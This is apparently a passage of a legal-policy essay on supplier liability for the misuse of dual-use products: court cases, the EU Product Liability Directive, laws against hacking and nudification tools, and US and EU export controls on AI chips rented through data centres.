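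In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs claimed that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by the Islamic State group (ISIS). According to the complaint, the companies knew ISIS supporters were using their platforms to recruit and raise money, failed to remove many of the accounts, and ran algorithms that recommended the group's posts. Lawfare reports that the plaintiffs could show that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies had played a role in it, but not that the companies had given "knowing and substantial assistance". The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the Supreme Court, quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, called the relationship "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". The ruling left room for a stricter statute. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* contrasts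 it with a 2010 case in which the Court broadly interpreted a ban on "material support" for terrorists.

*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, decided in 2025, came closest to the problem of a long supply chain. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor. A federal statute shields gun companies from most lawsuits, so Mexico had to show that they had knowingly helped dealers make illegal sales to traffickers. The Court had "little doubt" that such sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not identified the dealers or shown that manufacturers paid attention to firms "two levels down". According to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, Mexico claimed that the manufacturers received official tracing data on the great majority of the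 illegal sales. The Court saw no grounds for thinking that they often received such data. It also cited *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case in which it had upheld a drug wholesaler's conviction, for the point that a seller of generally available goods must do more than sell them to be liable for buyers' crimes.

The appeals court had seen the same facts differently. It imagined a manufacturer, a distributor and a dealer standing side by side at the border, passing guns to a group that included eight well-known cartel agents, and then filling the next order. In that example, the manufacturer is plainly helping. The disagreement was about whether the real manufacturers could see who ended up with their guns. Publishers of open weights usually cannot see who ends up with their models, because a file may pass through a hosting site and several fine-tuners before a criminal gets it. A company that runs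 a model for account holders and reads its own logs is much closer to the position of the manufacturer in the court's example.

Cox, the internet provider in the 2026 case, knew more than the manufacturers did because each notice it received identified a particular connection. During the period in question, it closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case* reports that a manager responsible for piracy told his team to "F the DMCA", referring to the copyright statute that protects providers who cut off repeat infringers. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. The majority considered the dispute about Cox's attitude irrelevant because Cox had neither encouraged infringement nor tailored its service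 to it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept open a claim for aiding and abetting. Under that older doctrine, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody can count as intending the shooting. Cox lacked that knowledge because each notice identified only a connection, which anyone in a household or university residence might have been using. Sotomayor objected that, under the majority's rule, a provider would not be liable for selling a connection to a customer who said another provider had cut him off for piracy.

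The two opinions would give suppliers different incentives. Under Sotomayor's approach, a supplier that finds out exactly who is misusing its product takes on legal risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to look. Under the majority's approach, neither knowing about misuse nor failing to act on it creates that risk. The law firm Knobbe Martens thinks the ruling could affect generative AI services. The ruling does not settle liability for injuries caused by a product that is itself unsafe, which product liability law covers.

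### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was careful and knew nothing of the defect. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The Directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, so a model already on the market, such as Kimi K2.5, stays under the old rules. Member states must pass their own laws to implement it, and Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

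Under the Directive, software, including AI systems, now counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Information does not count as a product, and the preamble gives e-books, media files and "mere source code" as examples of information. A dataset sold by itself looks like information. Model weights are harder to classify, because a file of weights does nothing until a program runs it but then determines most of what the program does. The Directive has no specific rule for them. They might also count as a component, which can be an intangible item built into a product. A component's manufacturer shares liability if the component made the finished product defective.

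Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer made or supplied it outside the course of a commercial activity. Uploading code to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial, and the work of non-profit organisations usually does not either. Charging a price does count, as does supplying software in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds exempt software into a product and sells it, the company is liable for defects in that software and the volunteers who wrote it are not. This largely avoids making free publishers pay for harm when they have no income from the software.

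The Directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software will be harder to apply to some open-weight models than to others. The university institute behind K2-Horizon published its models with their code and data under a permissive licence, and a similar release next year would have a good claim to the exemption. Moonshot also gives away its weights, but it sells access to the same models. Because the Directive's definition of commercial supply includes products that a business supplies free of charge, a court could treat the free download as part of Moonshot's business. The court would also have to decide whether weights without training code are open-source software, which the preamble describes as software whose source code is openly shared.

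Liability for misuse depends largely on what "defective" means. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. That includes some misuse, such as the inattention of a tired machine operator or the behaviour of children. But the preamble's explanation of when courts may presume a defect limits foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse does not require the behaviour to be lawful. If courts apply the preamble's limit to defects in general, a victim could not argue that a model was defective simply because it was useful to a criminal.

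A criminal's involvement does not always protect the manufacturer, however. If a hacker opens a smart lock through a security flaw that made it less safe than people could expect, the hacker's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The EU has rejected the free-choice objection outright in such cases. Fraud committed with a voice model is a different matter if the model worked properly.

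The Directive also would not compensate the defrauded pensioners for the money they lost. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for purely financial loss, or for discrimination or an invasion of privacy by itself. It covers medically certified psychological harm, so a pensioner who became clinically depressed after the fraud would have suffered a recognised kind of damage, but would still have to prove a defect.

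A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it, becomes a manufacturer. It is not liable if it proves that the defect lies in a part it did not affect, which would be hard to show after fine-tuning. Contract terms cannot exclude liability to the injured person. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence brings foreseeability back into a no-fault system, although the standard is what science could have discovered rather than what the company knew. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

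The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers have split over bringing such rules back. A Green member who supported them said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The new Directive already covers accidents like an exploding charger, but not cases like the pensioners', where the product worked and the loss was money.

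## Tools made for a harmful purpose

Some products do harm because they work as their makers planned. A court would find no defect in a program that steals passwords or a website that makes fake nude images from people's photographs, so legislators have made producing or supplying some of these tools an offence in itself. These laws use a design-purpose test, a form of intended-use test in which much of the evidence comes from the tool itself. A court infers what the tool is for from what it does, its features and how its maker presents it.

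### Four laws on hacking and copying tools

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime obliges members to criminalise certain hacking tools. The UK created a similar offence in 2006, in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, and Germany followed in 2007 with section 202c of its Criminal Code. In the United States, section 1201 of the copyright statute, added in 1998, bans tools for breaking the digital locks on films, music and software.

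| Law | What the tool must be | What the accused must intend or believe | Protection for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | "Designed or adapted primarily" for computer crime | Intends that someone use it for such a crime | Excludes work with no criminal purpose, such as authorised testing |
| UK, section 3A | Any article, including a program or data | Intends criminal use or, when supplying, believes it likely | No separate exemption; depends on the tester's intent and belief |
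| Germany, section 202c | A program whose purpose is to access or intercept data illegally | Intends to prepare such a crime | Comes from a 2009 court ruling |
| US, section 1201 | "Primarily designed or produced" to break a lock, or of little other commercial use, or marketed for it | Nothing for civil liability; wilfulness and a profit motive for criminal liability | Narrow exceptions, including one for authorised security testing |

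The Convention's drafters considered covering only tools with no lawful use, but thought prosecutors could rarely prove that a tool had none. They also rejected covering every tool and relying on the accused's intent alone. They compromised on tools "designed or adapted primarily" for committing an offence, and said in their explanatory report that they expected this to exclude most dual-use tools. A prosecutor has to prove both the tool's purpose and the accused's intent, so a consultant who writes a password-stealer to test a bank's defences at its request commits no offence.

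Section 3A has no design requirement, and a person can commit the offence by supplying a tool that they believe is likely to be used in a crime. If "likely" means that somebody will probably misuse the tool, the publisher of any popular vulnerability scanner meets the test, but if it means that each copy will probably be used in a crime, hardly any publisher does. Under official guidance, prosecutors in England and Wales should consider whether a tool is on general sale and widely used for legitimate purposes, which reduces the uncertainty. A tool's design is therefore still relevant as evidence, although section 3A does not mention it.

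German security professionals had the opposite worry. Section 202c refers to a program's purpose, but a program has no purpose of its own, so they feared prosecutors would treat any program capable of intrusion as illegal. The head of a security company and a university lecturer were among those who complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court rejected their complaints because the section did not threaten their work. It held that a program is covered only if its developer wrote or modified it with the crime in mind and that aim is outwardly visible, for example in the program's features or advertising. A consultant who obtains real malware to test a client's systems does not commit the offence either, because the consultant is not preparing a crime.

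The American rule is the strictest because a supplier can be liable without any bad intent. In a case about DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, the defendants argued that its authors wanted to build a DVD player for computers running Linux, a free operating system. In 2000 a federal judge in New York held that this motive did not matter because the program's function was to defeat the encryption. The outcome depended on how the court described the purpose, since the same few lines of code decrypted discs, which was forbidden, and let people watch films they had bought, which sounds harmless. The exceptions are also narrower for supplying a tool than for using one. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups such as good-faith security researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks, but not from the separate ban on supplying the tools.

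### The dispute over intrusion software

Export officials later tried to define hacking tools by their technical behaviour. European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and in December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries then coordinated their export controls, added controls relating to "intrusion software". The definition covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, if it also extracted or altered data, or changed a program's normal operation so that the program ran outside instructions. The controls applied to the systems that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, and to the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not cover the software itself; otherwise, anyone who took an infected phone abroad would have been exporting a controlled item.

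In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed to put the listing into American law. Exporters would have needed a licence for any country except Canada. Officials would generally have refused licences for products that could hide an intruder's presence or exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about.

Security researchers objected that the definition described their everyday work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher usually writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to make the target run outside instructions, which is also what the spyware did. Because the controls included knowledge, a researcher might have needed a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign software company, or even to a colleague of another nationality. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. The department received more than 250 comments, most of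 them critical. Later that year HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complexity of the controls. Researchers at the contest win prizes for revealing flaws that manufacturers then fix. HP's withdrawal shows that the controls hindered defenders even though the American rule never took effect in that form.

The United States went back to its Wassenaar partners, and in December 2017 they exempted the exchange of technical knowledge for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. They also narrowed the listing for software that operates intrusion software to cover only "command and control". A Commerce Department rule issued in October 2021, effective March 2022, kept the listing but added an exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets most of the listed items go to most countries without a licence. The exception has limits for some government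 buyers and for embargoed countries, and it does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

After eight years, the rule depended on who used a tool rather than on what the tool was. A penetration test differs from a criminal break-in because the system's owner has permitted it, and inspecting the code cannot reveal that permission. The listing has still been useful against companies whose whole business was spyware. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with supplying surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without an export licence.

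### Nudification systems and image generators

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, has banned "nudification" systems since 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems whose "intended purpose" is to generate the forbidden images, and those that foreseeably produce them and lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". An app that advertises undressing is therefore illegal because of its purpose, but a general image service can also be illegal because it lacks filters.

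Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. Developers may still build systems that can generate nude images, but a system intended for intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of everyone who appears in them.

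According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, which may not be much of a deterrent. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still reachable in the EU on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect. That is too soon to judge enforcement, but even in these cases, which are the easiest for a purpose test, regulators still have to find the operators and make them comply.

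In the UK, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence since 29 June 2026 to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The prosecution has to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the thing was for that use, but does not have to prove what the maker privately intended. The maker has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the creation of images without consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

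Hanson and Levitt (2026), the ministers responsible, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the offence covers apps, websites, bots and AI models, whether or not the people in the images agreed. Consent is relevant only to the maker's defence. Under the EU ban's safeguards condition, the absence of safeguards is part of the violation, whereas in Britain a maker who has supplied a generator must prove that safeguards were in place.

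British law already bans child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a separate offence for anyone who makes or adapts a thing to produce such images, or to help somebody produce them, and for anyone who possesses or supplies a thing "made or adapted" for that use. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence had not come into force by late August 2026, when the government's legislation website still listed it as prospective.

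A supplier or possessor has a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was. A person who made or adapted it has no such defence, presumably because they can be expected to know what it was. "Thing" includes electronic information, so the offence could cover a file of model weights and perhaps a dataset assembled to train a model. In this respect it is wider than the EU ban, which applies to AI systems.

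### Permission to test

In the Budapest Convention, "authorised testing" usually means that a computer's owner has agreed to the test. Nobody can give that kind of permission for child abuse images, and in Britain making even one is normally a crime. Developers therefore risked prosecution for testing their own safeguards, as a speaker in the House of Lords pointed out (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

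Since 29 June 2026, the Act has allowed ministers to make regulations giving a defence to people they authorise to investigate whether a technology was made to produce illegal images or could be used to produce them. The regulations can set conditions and fees, and create fines for breaches. Nobody is protected until ministers have made the regulations and authorised particular testers. Approving named testers suits material this harmful, and a few specialist organisations could do much of the work. It is less suitable for independent researchers, who found many of the flaws in ordinary software without government approval.

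The new defence can cover the child abuse image-generator offence but not the nudification-tool offence, although ministers can change the list of offences it covers. Suppose a safety researcher retrains an image model to test how easily its filters can be removed. The researcher has then adapted something that can generate intimate images. Without the new defence, the researcher would have to argue that a reasonable person would not regard the model as being for that use, or that keeping it on a locked computer was a reasonable step. A court might accept either argument.

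The EU leaves much of this to its member states. Under the child abuse ban, the preamble allows "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) where national law gives a defence. For images of adults, testers can avoid the problem by using photographs of consenting colleagues.

### An image model, its variant and a security agent

Suppose a company trains a general image model on a billion pictures, including paintings, medical photographs and family snapshots. Nobody has built a feature for undressing people, but the model can do it because it has learned what clothes, faces and bodies look like and can combine them. The only evidence of harmful design a court could find would be a missing filter, so tests like Article 6 and the British "made or adapted" test would not cover the model. Only a rule about safeguards would. Such a rule is already needed, because in January 2026 people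 used Grok, the general chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs posted on the social network X.

A stranger then downloads the model, trains it further on a small set of abuse images and shares the result. "Adapted" describes what this person did, and the training data is strong evidence of the purpose. Applying the word to the stranger also places the blame correctly, since the company made the original model for something else. But the stranger is hard to find. Under the Act, a hosting site that did not know what it was storing is not liable if it removes the file promptly once it knows.

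Many variants are harder to classify. Suppose an artist fine-tunes the same model to draw adult nudes and publishes the weights "for life drawing". The variant can also be used to nudify a photograph of a real woman. A British court would look at its name, sample images and training data, and could reasonably decide either way on whether it was a generator. If the court decided that it was, the artist would have to show that she had taken all reasonable steps, but she cannot check anybody's consent once she has given the file away. She would have to take those steps before release, for example by training the model not to reproduce real people's faces. If no such step is possible, the offence may amount to a ban on publishing the variant.

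A security-testing agent is an AI program that looks for flaws in a network, tries to exploit them and writes a report. Its maker would say it is for testing, but each action it takes against the network is an intrusion, and the judge in the DeCSS case looked at what the software did. An agent that asks for proof of the owner's permission and keeps a full log looks like a testing tool, unlike one that encrypts files and writes a ransom note. The ability to evade antivirus software proves little, because professional testers also need to know whether a client's defences would detect them.

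Security firms buy Cobalt Strike, an older commercial program that simulates attacks, for authorised tests, and criminals have used pirated copies for years. In June 2024 police from several countries, working with private companies, shut down 593 internet addresses that were hosting unlicensed copies, but left the product on sale. They identified which servers to target from the licences and the servers' activity, which they could not have done by inspecting the code. AI makes it even harder to tell which tools are made for harm, since a user may use a page of written instructions to make a general coding agent break into systems. The instructions might count as "data" under section 3A, but the agent's maker has not designed anything for crime.

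A design test is precise when nearly all of a tool's use is harmful. Suppose a nudification site has 5,000 users, of whom 95 per cent upload photographs of people who have not agreed. Closing it would stop 4,750 abusers and inconvenience 250 other people. Now suppose a general image service has 100 million users, of whom one in 10,000 does the same. Closing it would stop 10,000 abusers but shut out more than 99.9 million innocent users, and no sensible legislator would classify it as a nudification tool. A law that bans only purpose-built tools would therefore miss about two-thirds of the abusers in this example. A filter that stopped half of the abusers on the general service would prevent more abuse than closing the site, and would inconvenience other users far less than closing the service. The EU ban's safeguards condition is aimed at this larger group of abusers, and it requires precautions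 against foreseeable misuse whatever the service was built for.

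## Export controls: what a seller must know about the buyer's use

For goods such as computer chips, American export law bases a seller's duties on what the seller knows about the buyer. A law against tools made for crime would not cover a chip, even one bound for a weapons laboratory, because the chip is not designed for crime. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology that could also serve military or other harmful purposes.

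### From the item to the buyer

An exporter works through five questions:

1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover anything in the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods that depend on American technology. Advanced AI chips made in Taiwan usually qualify because their production relies on American software and machines. Freely published software and technology mostly fall outside, under the published exclusion.
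2. Is the item on the Commerce Control List? For AI chips, that depends mainly on processing performance.
3. Where is it going? A chip that needs a licence for China may need none for Japan.
4. Who will receive it? BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a risk. Even an unlisted item usually needs a licence if it is going to one of them.
5. What will the recipient use it for?

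The same questions apply after the item has left the United States. A Singaporean company that sends an American chip on to China is "reexporting" it, and one that gives the chip a new user or a new use inside Singapore is making an "in-country transfer". Either transaction may need an American licence.

The end-use rules are in *Part 744* of BIS's regulations. It starts with nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons, and also restricts what Americans may do personally to support such work. Later sections deal with military users, supercomputers and advanced chip factories. Some of these rules are catch-alls. Under *Section 744.22*, an exporter needs a licence for any item covered by the regulations, including an office chair, if it knows that the item is meant at least partly for military intelligence in China, Russia or several other countries.

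### "Knowledge" and red flags

Under export controls, "knowledge" covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, in the definition quoted in BIS's *Revised “Knowledge” Definition, Revision of “Red Flags” Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning more. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, the standard dates to 1996, and American law on foreign bribery uses the same concept for bribes paid through agents.

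Under Part 744, the buyer's intention is the one that counts. A company that hopes its lasers will end up in hospitals still needs a licence if it knows the customer wants them for missiles. This is much stricter than the copyright rule in the Cox case, where knowledge was not enough for liability. But the rule does not make sellers responsible for uses they can foresee only in general. A chip maker may be sure that some of its chips will eventually reach a weapons laboratory without knowing that any particular sale will lead there.

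In 2004 BIS proposed a foreseeability test, under which a seller would have had knowledge if a reasonable person in its position would have thought the forbidden use more likely than not. In return, a seller that reported its suspicions to BIS and resolved them would have had a safe harbour from punishment. BIS argued that little would change, since companies already treated "more likely than not" as a high probability. BIS (2006) withdrew the proposal after public comments. A careless seller that missed an obvious clue can therefore still argue that it was unaware, although the phrase "reason to know" in the regulations weakens that argument.

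When it made the proposal, BIS counted 149 businesses, a tiny fraction of American exporters, that had applied in 2003 for licences required because of what the seller knew about the end use or end user. The number may be low because forbidden uses are rare. It may also be low because companies can drop a sale when they discover a forbidden use, and have no reason to apply if they never discover it.

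BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* tells companies how to handle warning signs, which it calls red flags. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who offers cash for very expensive equipment, a customer who turns down routine installation, and an order whose final destination is a freight company. A seller that sees a red flag has to make inquiries. If the customer has a good explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should refuse the sale or ask BIS for a licence.

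A seller who sees no red flag can generally take the customer's word, with no duty to "go behind" it. This is a large concession, because a competent smuggler will avoid raising red flags. BIS limits it with a rule against "self-blinding". A company may not, for example, tell its sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they will use a product, and BIS would usually treat such a policy as making a violation worse. The company can also be responsible for what a single employee knows. In the Cox case, Justice Sotomayor's approach gave a cautious supplier some reason not to look into misuse. The rule on self-blinding removes part of that incentive, but it covers only information that reaches a company in the normal course of business, so it has little effect on a company that receives little information that way.

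### The "is informed" letter

Many sections of Part 744 allow BIS to notify a company that a particular export needs a licence, after which the company cannot claim it did not know a licence was required. In August 2022 BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell its A100 and H100 AI chips to China. Another letter, in April 2025, covered the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the published limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

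BIS can send a letter within days, without publishing a rule or asking for comments, so letters work well against products designed to fall just outside a control list. But a letter binds only the company that receives it. A rival may be free to keep selling a similar chip until BIS writes to it too, and outsiders may never see BIS's reasoning.

### The European catch-all clauses

The European Union's export regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, gives national authorities a larger role. Article 4 covers unlisted items that may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods exported illegally. The exporter needs a licence if its national authority has informed it of such a use. If the exporter is itself aware of the use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states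 can also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspecting such a use.

An American exporter who knows that a buyer intends a prohibited use has to apply for a licence on its own initiative, while a European one has to report what it knows and wait for a decision. The European procedure is easier on a small company that cannot judge whether its suspicions justify a licence. Its weakness is that "aware" has no definition comparable to that of the American term "knowledge", which expressly includes awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts.

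Article 5 applies the same procedure to unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be meant for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It responds to cases like the FinFisher spyware sales. The item must also be "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people through their data or communications, so Article 5 would not cover an ordinary server even if a secret police force bought it. Exporters are expected to carry out due diligence, and Article 5 judges what they are aware of by its findings. The American guidance, by contrast, starts from whatever information reaches the company.

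### A data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose an American company wants to sell 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a locally owned data centre in the Philippines. The operator plans to rent 1,000 of them, over the internet, to a language model developer whose parent company is in Shanghai. The chips will stay in the Philippines.

If the developer were buying the chips itself, the seller would need a licence. American rules restrict advanced chips for companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, which comprises about 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Guidance from June 2026 confirmed that this applies wherever in the world the company is, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the developer is only renting, and BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that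 providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years, then, the sale in the example would have needed no licence unless the seller knew of some forbidden use.

In a May policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that a seller might need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that it knows will use them to train AI models for companies based in the embargoed countries or Macau. The warning also covers data centres that switch chips they already own to such training, and Americans who support it. A licence is required only if they also know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reads this as two steps, in which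 training for a China-based customer is a red flag and the seller then has to find out about any military use.

In the Philippine example, the seller would have to ask who the developer's customers and investors are. If the developer says it is building a shopping assistant and nothing contradicts this, the seller could go ahead, although the finished model might be just as useful to an intelligence service. This kind of end-use test works for a machine tool that makes missile parts, since the buyer's orders and premises are likely to reveal its plans. It works badly for a general-purpose model, because the decision to put the model to military use may come after the seller ships the chips.

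Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, the licence requirement no longer depends on military purpose. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of the embargoed countries or Macau. BIS will decide applications case by case.

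"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's calculations per second with their numerical precision. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips, or 16,000 units each. The developer's 1,000 chips total 16 million units, so the sale needs a licence. If it rented 700, the total would be 11.2 million and this rule would not apply. Splitting the order between two sites would not necessarily avoid the rule, since Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that facilities are counted together if a network joins them to share work as a single whole.

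The threshold limits speed but not the total amount of computing, so a developer willing to wait can stay under it and still do a lot of computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that the final training run of V3, its main model of late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. On 700 chips, that would take 4,000 hours, or five and a half months. A much larger model would take years and be obsolete by the time it was finished. The rule therefore hinders developers of the largest models far more than those content to follow a year or two behind.

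The rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership by people in the embargoed countries. Under the older guidance, a seller with no red flags could rely on the Philippine operator's assurance. Now it has to check the parent companies of the operator's tenants, although the licence requirement still depends on "knowledge". If the operator takes on the Shanghai tenant only after delivery, the operator needs the licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

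BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption depends entirely on how the chips are used. A tenant could rent 1,000 chips for a recommender system and train a language model on them at night. The seller could not detect this, and the operator might notice only by monitoring the tenant's work closely, which many customers would dislike.

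The table compares the two policies for the Philippine sale, assuming that the seller knows what the table describes.

| What the Shanghai company's subsidiary does | May 2025 statement | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a shopping assistant on 1,000 chips | Red flag; no licence if inquiries show no military or weapons use | Licence needed |
| Runs a finished model on 1,000 chips | Outside the statement, which concerns training | Licence needed |
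| Trains a shop's recommender system on 1,000 chips | Red flag, as for any AI model | Exempt |
| Trains a model for Chinese military intelligence on 500 chips | Licence needed | Below the threshold, but Section 744.22 still requires a licence |

If the data centre were in Malaysia, the seller would need a licence whoever the tenants were. The new rule requires one for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS did not give its evidence for each country. A destination rule is cruder than an end-use rule and burdens honest Malaysian firms, but a customs officer can apply it without knowing anything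 about the tenants. The new rule also formally repealed the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its control on model weights.

### How well the promises hold

A licence usually comes with more promises. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Applicants must also give BIS a list of remote users connected with eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The laboratory can check the chips and officials can count shipments, but BIS depends on the recipient for customer screening and information about remote users.

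The available figures suggest that buyers have broken such promises on a large scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median would be enough to fill about 185 data centres to the new rule's threshold. The range is so wide that nobody outside the trade knows the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten.

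Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, is the most prominent current case. Inquisitr, citing other outlets, reports that it bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, arranged nearly $12 billion of orders for Chinese companies, and is accused of using subsidiaries to funnel hundreds of thousands of processors into China. No court has ruled on these accusations. On 23 November 2026 BIS put seven companies on the Entity List over the risk of diversion. One of them was Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (CNA, 2026) reports that Malaysia then advised its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven.

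Speedmatrix also shows why smuggling chips and renting out their computing power need separate treatment. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, the chips were at the location listed in the paperwork, but the Chinese customer still got the computing power. Whether such arrangements were lawful before November 2026 is disputed. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable, understandably, given what the agency had been telling cloud companies since 2009.

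Prosecutors have won some cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that used false paperwork to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or less than 4 per cent of the think tank's median estimate for a single year.

The largest penalties have fallen on established companies. The hard drive maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling $1.1 billion of drives to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei without licences. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. It had sold to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and was buying under another name. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was, and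 according to prosecutors a sales manager told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters. The knowledge standard worked well here because there were emails to find and the company could pay, but a shell company may leave no emails and have no money.

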